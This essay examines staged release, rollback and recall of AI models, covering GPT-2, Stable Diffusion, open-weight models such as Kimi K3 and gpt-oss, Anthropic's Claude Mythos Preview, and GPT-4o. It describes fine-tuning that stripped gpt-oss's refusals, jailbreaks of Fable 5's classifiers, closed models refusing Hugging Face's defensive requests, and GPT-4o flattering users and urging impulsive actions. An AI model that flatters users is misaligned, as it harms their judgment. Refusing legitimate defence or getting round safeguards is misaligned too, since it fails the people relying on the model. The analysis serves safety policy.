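OpenAI's first simple detector of GPT-2 text was 88% accurate on text from the smallest version but only 74% accurate on text from the largest (guessing would score 50%). A stronger detector later reached about 95% on the largest. Detectors trained on text from the smaller versions did worse on text from the larger ones. This is a problem for staged release, which relies on what people learn at one stage remaining true at the next.

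OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but only a few explicit plans and no direct misuse on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion, which had died down by mid-May, to press coverage of the announcement. They concede that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The low level of observed misuse may mean that the delay helped or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and the release does not show which.

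### What critics said, and what staging could do

Some researchers thought that withholding GPT-2 hurt defenders. Zellers and colleagues built GROVER, a similar model that generates fake news. They found that it could detect its own and related models' output with 92% accuracy, and argued for releasing large generators as a defense. Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also enables misuse and that no such defense is impenetrable.

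Others doubted that OpenAI could hold the model back. In August 2019 two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his own replication but changed his mind after talking to researchers. OpenAI accepted that secrecy would no longer work, since it had already described the method and released smaller versions. It also said it had mostly been unable to find out how far other groups had got, so it was choosing its delays without knowing when another group might release a similar model.

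If OpenAI had discovered a serious fraud campaign running on the 355-million-parameter model in June, it could have postponed the 774-million version, but the fraudsters would have kept their copies. Releasing larger models in stages limited the harm to what people could do with the largest one already published. This approach works if misuse shows up before the next release, and if a smaller model does minor damage before a larger one does major damage. The GPT-2 release did not test whether these conditions hold, because OpenAI found no misuse that would have made it want to withdraw a model.

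It was also unclear who should judge the evidence at each stage. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Outside auditors could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would cut them off.

### The Stable Diffusion leak

A developer can keep a release reversible for longer by hosting the model first, so that people use it over the internet without holding a copy. Stability AI did this in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Serious research on a model's social effects generally takes longer than that, at least several weeks and sometimes years.

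Stability AI already planned to publish the weights, so the leak brought the date forward, but it also took away the company's chance to change its mind. A hosted stage is reversible only as long as nobody steals or leaks the weights, and each additional person with a copy makes a leak more likely. Solaiman and colleagues had noted this trade-off in 2019. If each partner independently has a 2% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% with four partners and 64% with fifty. Letting partners query the model on the developer's servers avoids much of this risk, though some research needs the weights themselves.

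Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, put its Kimi K3 model online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). Between those dates, while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, British and American government testers released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

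The British testers, however, planned to run their standard set of cyber tests only after the weights were public, when a bad result could no longer change the release. Delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights have grown overall, but the analysis firm RedMonk thinks the reason has shifted from safety reviews to commercial judgment, as reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. A commercial delay could still give outside testers time to test the model if they get access to it.

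### How far open models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models on a general index of ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts this lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Several earlier open-weight flagships were two to six months behind at launch.

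The lag is longer for hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so this doesn't establish that the gap is widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that tighter limits on chips and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) could widen the gap, leaving Chinese developers up to nine months behind.

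So when a closed developer decides that an ability is safe only behind monitoring and filters, it has roughly three months before people can download a model of similar general ability without those protections. For hacking, the lag is perhaps half a year. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare. Once it ends, no company can withdraw the ability, however good its own rollback system is.

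Holding a closed model back for two more months does not always delay the open version by two months. Suppose a closed developer could release in January and open developers would match it in April. If the closed developer waits until March and the open developers are making progress on their own, they will still publish in April, and defenders will have had the closed model for one month instead of three. If the open developers depend on distilling the closed model, their version may slip to June. The truth is probably between these cases. In either case, early access for selected defenders, which Anthropic arranged with Claude Mythos Preview, can preserve their head start.

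Hardware requirements add some delay. One recommended setup for running Kimi K3 uses dozens of specialized chips, and Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, describes it as open but says most people who have it can't run it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But criminals can rent computers, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models' performance within a year or less.

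Open models can already do serious damage at modest cost. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A company hosting a model that did this could restrict it the same day, but GLM-5.3's weights are already public, so the remaining option is to ship updates faster.

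### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI kept its leading models closed after GPT-2, then returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss. Because OpenAI could not fix the model after release, it tried to find out beforehand how dangerous other people could make it.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played a skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars and could train an existing model much further but not build one from scratch. They made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused a request. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

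After the biology training, the model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer, but it still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's internal tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

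The hacking training achieved very little. Wallace and colleagues used 264 practice challenges, and the gains on professional-level challenges were within the margin of error. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too early or wasting time on slow commands. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field, even after this training.

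This is a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses dangerous requests, since an attacker can modify the model. But it measures only the worst that OpenAI could do in 2025, with fairly small training sets and basic tools. The weights will still be available when someone invents better techniques, which earlier work found can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation. The developer of a hosted model can repeat its tests and tighten the safeguards after release, but for an open-weight model, the estimate made before release has to cover everything that people will later learn to do with it.

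OpenAI also asked how much danger gpt-oss would add to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues had given the other models no comparable extra training, so if anything they underestimated those models. They judged the added risk small, which seems right on this evidence, because withholding a model protects very little if a would-be attacker can already download an equally capable one.

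This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. If each new release is allowed to be 5% better than the best existing open model at some dangerous skill, fifteen releases can roughly double that skill, though each step looks small. The baseline can't fall again, because nobody can recall the earlier models. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

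The baseline has already risen considerably. In AISI's tests, by mid-2026 GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could get about a third of the way through a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network before stalling. The comparison is rough because AISI's simulations differ from OpenAI's and had no active defenders.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

So far, developers can build only weak protections into the weights that later users can't remove, which makes the decision to release them harder. Monitoring, filters and account bans all require control over access. Refusal training remains in the released model, but AISI says people with the weights can often reverse it easily, and safeguards barely hindered its own tests of open models. In the gpt-oss study, refusals fell to nearly zero while general ability stayed intact.

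Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that attackers have less to recover. *Deep ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can make a model resistant to tampering. OpenAI tried a milder version with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The remaining half of the data may still have been enough to learn from.

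Thoroughly filtering the training data looks more promising than refusal training, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge rather than unlock it. But filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a model can be useful without certain facts about pathogens, while much of what makes it good at attacking software also makes it good at writing and repairing software. Even in biology, someone with the missing documents could train the model on them.

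### The case for open release

Some research requires the weights. AISI uses open models in its own work on model transparency, and outsiders helped work out how to detect GPT-2's writing. Open weights also benefit users. A hospital, for example, can run an open model without sending patient data to another company or worrying that the provider will change or retire it. A company that can withdraw a bad model to protect the public can also withdraw a good one that people depend on.

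Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which is partly advocacy, also argues that if a few companies control access to AI, they could decide who may use it and for what. It gives the examples of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. These examples strongly support open release in general, but they give much less support for publishing the weights of the most capable models, because a model small enough for a phone is far less capable than one that can plan an attack on a corporate network.

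Defensive use is a harder case, because defenders may need the same dangerous skills as attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help. According to @IT, the models refused because of their safeguards, and the company turned to GLM. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can protect against millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

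The refusals were a failure of the closed models, and an open model solved the problem. But closed developers could also solve much of it by giving vetted defenders access to a version that refuses less, and they could withdraw that access if someone abused it.

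## Claude Mythos Preview: widening access in steps

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at hacking. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organizations access so they could repair their software first. Nine weeks later it released a model of the same class to everyone, with filters on the dangerous abilities.

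Staging access by user is meant to give defenders time, keep a model away from most people who would misuse it, and let the developer cut off access if something goes wrong. Anthropic had to withdraw the model three days after the general release, and it could do so because, unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, it had not published the weights.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations |
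| 2 June | Mythos Preview: about 150 more organizations, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters: Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: nobody |
| 26 June | Mythos 5: a set of US organizations |
| 1 July | Fable 5: the public again |
| August | Mythos 5: business customers could get its findings without using it directly |
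| 6 October | Advanced hacking abilities: vetted security professionals, at three levels of access |

### What the first users got

The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The other organizations with access built or maintained critical software. They were to use the model for defense, such as searching their own code for flaws or simulating attacks on their systems. The partners were to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

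To hack software, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could abuse, and then build an exploit, a working way to abuse it. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at both. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In Linux, it had combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine.

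Outside tests support the claim about exploits better than the claim about finding flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploits, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months).

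Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at 21 large organizations, whose published counts of serious flaws in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI thinks the new model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

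If that is right, Anthropic was mostly withholding the ability to write exploits, which is better to withhold than the ability to find flaws. Exploits help defenders confirm that a flaw is real, but attackers need them. Meanwhile, defenders outside the program could have started searching for flaws with models already on sale.

### More reports than maintainers could fix

In the first month, the partners together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's 22 May update. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla could do this because it had its own code and engineers.

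Open-source software often depends on a few volunteer maintainers. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 that the model had rated as serious, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were of high or critical severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and to its knowledge maintainers had patched 97.

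Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days that developers usually get before a flaw becomes public, and that maintainers fix some flaws without announcing the fix. It also conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes an analysis by the security firm Tuskira, which found about 25 reports a day and 1.5 credited repairs a day. Tuskira treats all the reports as verified, although Anthropic had sent 1,129 without checking them. Maintainers acknowledged the median report in about five hours, but writing, testing and shipping a fix took far longer.

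The backlog then grew from about 1,500 reports without a known patch in May to nearly 4,500 on 2 November, although the patched share doubled from 6% to 12%. By the later date, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches. These figures cover Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code with several Claude models and exclude what partners fixed in their own products.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, based on the individual entries in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic updates that ledger in infrequent batches, so 217 may be out of date. By either count, most of the reports had no known fix.

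The quality of the reports is also in dispute. According to Anthropic's dashboard, 94.2% of the findings reviewed by security firms were real, but nearly two-thirds of the reports had gone to maintainers without that review. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports and analyzed 34. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so new vulnerabilities in it are hard to find, but its maintainers still have to investigate false reports.

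### The evidence for general release

Anthropic made the release depend on safeguards rather than on defenders repairing a certain share of the flaws. In April it planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. On 22 May it said no company had strong enough safeguards, and on 2 June *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated that Anthropic had yet to develop them. Anthropic widened access anyway in the same announcement, but only to organizations whose software was very widely used. For most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

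One week later Anthropic judged its safeguards robust enough and released Claude Fable 5. It had been working on them for months and had doubled the staff working on them in the final month, so the last tests may have shown that they were ready. But Anthropic did not specify in its April, May and early June announcements what test result would be good enough, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model met the original standard or Anthropic changed it.

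Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are Anthropic's names for two configurations of one model. When a Fable 5 user asks for help with an exploit, a classifier detects the request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user is told about the switch. The older model also answers most questions about biology and chemistry, as well as apparent attempts at distillation. Anthropic reported that these switches happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The public therefore got the new model for most work, while requests on dangerous subjects go to a model that was already public. If the classifiers work, the release adds little to what an attacker could already do.

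Anthropic gave several kinds of evidence that they would hold:

- With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tests, although nobody was trying to get around the filters in those tests.
- An outside partner sent it single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known tricks, and it complied with none.
- More than 1,000 hours of work by outside researchers competing for rewards produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.
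- AISI, however, had made progress toward one in a brief first look.

Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could detect and block them before anyone used them widely. It therefore began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including from business customers. In terms of the condition for recovery, Anthropic was trying to detect jailbreaks sooner and lengthen the time an attacker needed.

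### The recall of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. They had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called this a narrow jailbreak and objected that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with clear technical grounds.

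Anthropic later tested the report's examples on other models. Several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the recall denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But the government did not have those results on 12 June, and a report of one bypass could have been the first sign of a larger one.

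Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the disagreement using the term "safety margin" in its own sense. The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Someone who gets past them may therefore reach only the mostly harmless work in this margin. Anthropic says the Amazon technique did only that. Anthropic trained another classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming.

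On 26 June, the government let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed blocked (Fortune, 2026). The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days without it.

So the deployment was reversible in practice, even though Anthropic said it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people. But the recall was crude because it cut off the defenders along with everyone else, and many of Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the public regained Fable 5. Still, a mistaken recall can be undone, which is an argument for acting early on weak evidence.

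Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first two criteria.

### Unauthorized users from the first day

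A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company, Mercor. According to the news site TNW, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

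When Bloomberg reported this on 21 April, two weeks after the launch, the group still had access and had used the model regularly, though not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

Unlike whoever leaked Stable Diffusion, the group had not taken the weights, so Anthropic could cut off its access after learning how the group was getting in. But revoking access only works against users the developer knows about, and in two weeks a competent attacker could collect many exploits that no one could take back.

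David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The leak reportedly happened through a supplier, so choosing partners carefully would not have prevented it. Restricting access still left far fewer people able to misuse the model than a public release would have.

In August Anthropic found a way to add users without adding as much risk. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes how business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code, list its flaws and suggest fixes. Customers cannot ask the model for an exploit this way, and a person has to approve each patch.

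### Was there enough time?

Sixty-three days passed between the start of Glasswing on 7 April and the general release on 9 June. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months after a flaw is privately reported for companies to have a fix running. Maintainers have to write the fix, then security databases and scanners have to pick it up, and companies commonly spend two to six weeks testing an update before installing it. By that estimate, even a flaw that Anthropic reported on the first day would usually still have been unpatched somewhere at the general release.

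The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Because patches reveal the flaws they fix, a burst of them may briefly increase the risk to anyone slow to install them.

Defenders kept their head start after the general release because Fable 5's classifiers withheld the strongest hacking abilities from the public. The head start lasts until someone breaks the classifiers or offers the same abilities without them. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that a developer keeping to the earlier trend would match Mythos Preview at writing exploits about seven months after April, in early November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. By early November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of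 the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

Attackers had made little visible use of these flaws by then. By 9 November, VulnCheck had tracked 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, and knew of attackers exploiting two. One was in Ghost, a publishing platform, and let a person without an account read a site's database. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, or that the worst flaws were still secret. An attack on a flaw that Claude found also doesn't show that the attacker used Claude, and VulnCheck offers no evidence of what tools the attackers used in the two known cases.

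VulnCheck's count of duplicates is more worrying. By November the ledger listed more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. Some of that increase is probably due to late bookkeeping. But if other people keep finding the same flaws independently, attackers can find them too, even when Anthropic has told only the maintainer.

### Objections to selective access

Glasswing let one private company decide who would be protected first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes the program as limited to a few major technology companies, and TNW reports that Europe got access only after a standoff. Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to harm smaller firms most, and those firms were the least likely to be invited.

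Anthropic replies that fixing a widely used product protects everyone who uses it, so a small group of partners can protect billions of people. This is a good argument for starting with Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but those fixes don't help a hospital that runs unusual software or can't install updates quickly. The June expansion added power, water and healthcare organizations, and partners from more than 15 countries. Anthropic also suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work, but in October the partners moved into another program that Anthropic runs.

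Others saw the restriction as advertising. Sam Altman, head of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but found the data odd and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

Epoch AI and AISI both found a real advance, so the danger was not invented, though calling a model too dangerous to sell certainly brings it attention. Keeping the details of an unpatched flaw secret is also normal practice, since they would help attackers. Anthropic partly answers Schneier by publishing a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from the details, and when Anthropic later releases them, anyone can check that they match. By November it had published hashes for only about a fifth of its claimed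 findings, so readers still had to take the total on trust.

The remaining objection is that restricting access achieves little if rivals catch up within months. Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models in 6 to 12 months, and open-weight models have recently been about half a year behind closed ones at hacking. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released, was two or three months ahead of the trend by Epoch AI's measure, so Mythos Preview's lead over its nearest competitor was less than seven months.

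A lead of a few months is still useful if defenders use it to install fixes, but Glasswing mostly produced reports. Giving the model to more people who look for flaws would add to the backlog of reports waiting for fixes. In August, Anthropic moved some of its money toward repairs with a $35 million fund for open-source security. However, the fund provides credits for using Anthropic's models, which TNW points out only help projects that already have people to use them.

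## GPT-4o: rolling back a model already in use

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter its users. Within five days the company had returned all users to an earlier version. The rollback worked technically, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice, and the earlier version also flattered users, though less. When OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o altogether in August, users objected and the company brought it back within days.

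### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to relying too much on short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail.

OpenAI trained the update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so the new signal probably favored flattery. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal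 that had limited flattery.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how OpenAI chose the GPT-4o update. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving these versions to some users and comparing the results. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

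The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH, in what the company calls a "vibe check", and thought it felt off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that some expert testers found the behavior slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

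OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease, and it decided to release the update.

### Five days in April

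OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly admitted that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* gives the date).

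Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the problem quickly because it did not require replacing the model. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, since OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. It had reached all free users by Tuesday afternoon, as Fortune reported, and everyone by late that day.

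Detection therefore took about three days, and full correction took nearly two more. That is quick for a service with 500 million weekly users, and quick enough for a fault that was mostly embarrassing. It would have been too slow for anyone who acted on bad advice on the first evening. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Rolling it back would not have undone a commitment, such as a lease, that a user had already made on its advice.

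The rollback also left some of the sycophancy in place. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of the updates that Altman had just called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. A rollback removes only faults introduced after the version it restores, and the sycophancy had built up over more than one update.

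Earlier signs came in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporting covers other versions of the model and a much longer period than the few days the April update was in use, so these cases don't show what that update did. They do suggest that the more serious harm was harder to notice. A subtler version remained the default until August, after the obviously flattering one had been withdrawn in less than a week.

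### What a small trial can detect

Trials with a small number of users are a standard stage between internal testing and full release. Suppose testers observe *n* independent sessions and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on medical trials, gives the exact solution, and for large *n* it is very close to a simple fraction:

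**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

After 300,000 clean sessions, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1 in 100,000. At a billion sessions a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the trial can't establish that.

Failures that affect only certain people are easy to miss for the same reason. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused these signs. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about an even chance of including nobody in that group, in which case it couldn't show how the model responds to them.

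*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a partial solution. Its method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a given bad behavior, even when that probability is tiny, rather than only counting failures. The highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so testers can extrapolate to a larger number. The forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested. A developer could use this to learn something about 300 million sessions from 300,000, provided it knows which behavior to look for.

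The problem with OpenAI's trial was that it measured whether people liked the answers and came back, and flattery improved both. A larger trial using the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The flattery was so common that users noticed it immediately, so even a few hundred sessions would have contained plenty of examples.

The formula can account for this problem. If testers recognize only a fraction *s* of failures, the upper limit becomes 3/(*sn*). Testers who catch half of them can rule out only rates above 1 in 50,000 after 300,000 clean sessions. As *s* approaches zero, the trial can no longer rule out any failure rate, however many people take part. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how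 long. Length matters for chatbots too, because a trial of a few days can't show a dependence that takes months to develop.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. Most of these changes should improve testers' ability to recognize failures, which was the weakness in April.

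Expanding the release more slowly would also have helped. If a developer has a billion sessions a day and starts with 1% of them, 10 million sessions use the update on the first day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would then cause about 100 failures that day instead of 10,000. OpenAI expanded the release from a small trial to everyone in about a day, so almost all of its users had the update before complaints reached the people who could withdraw it.

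### Why GPT-4o was hard to retire

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. The switch had a good safety case because GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, also found it better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

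Users protested within hours. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes users mourning models that had served them as therapists and friends. Over the following weekend, Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, and let some subscribers keep it. VentureBeat reported that all paying users had it back by 12 August and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

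*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the #Keep4o campaign on X. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described a practical dependence, such as work routines built around it, and about 6% did both. Many users also resented having no choice, and one compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent taking away a child's plate. The study shows why some people objected but not how common their feelings were, because the posts came from only 381 accounts and people who join a protest campaign are likely to be unusually attached.

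OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT on 29 January 2026, and it took effect on 13 February. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and users got about two weeks. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had made newer models warmer and their personalities more adjustable, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that was probably several hundred thousand people.

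Business and education customers kept access for longer, and could use GPT-4o in their customized versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers who build the model into their own software can use two dated versions until 14 January 2027, more than 17 months after OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT.

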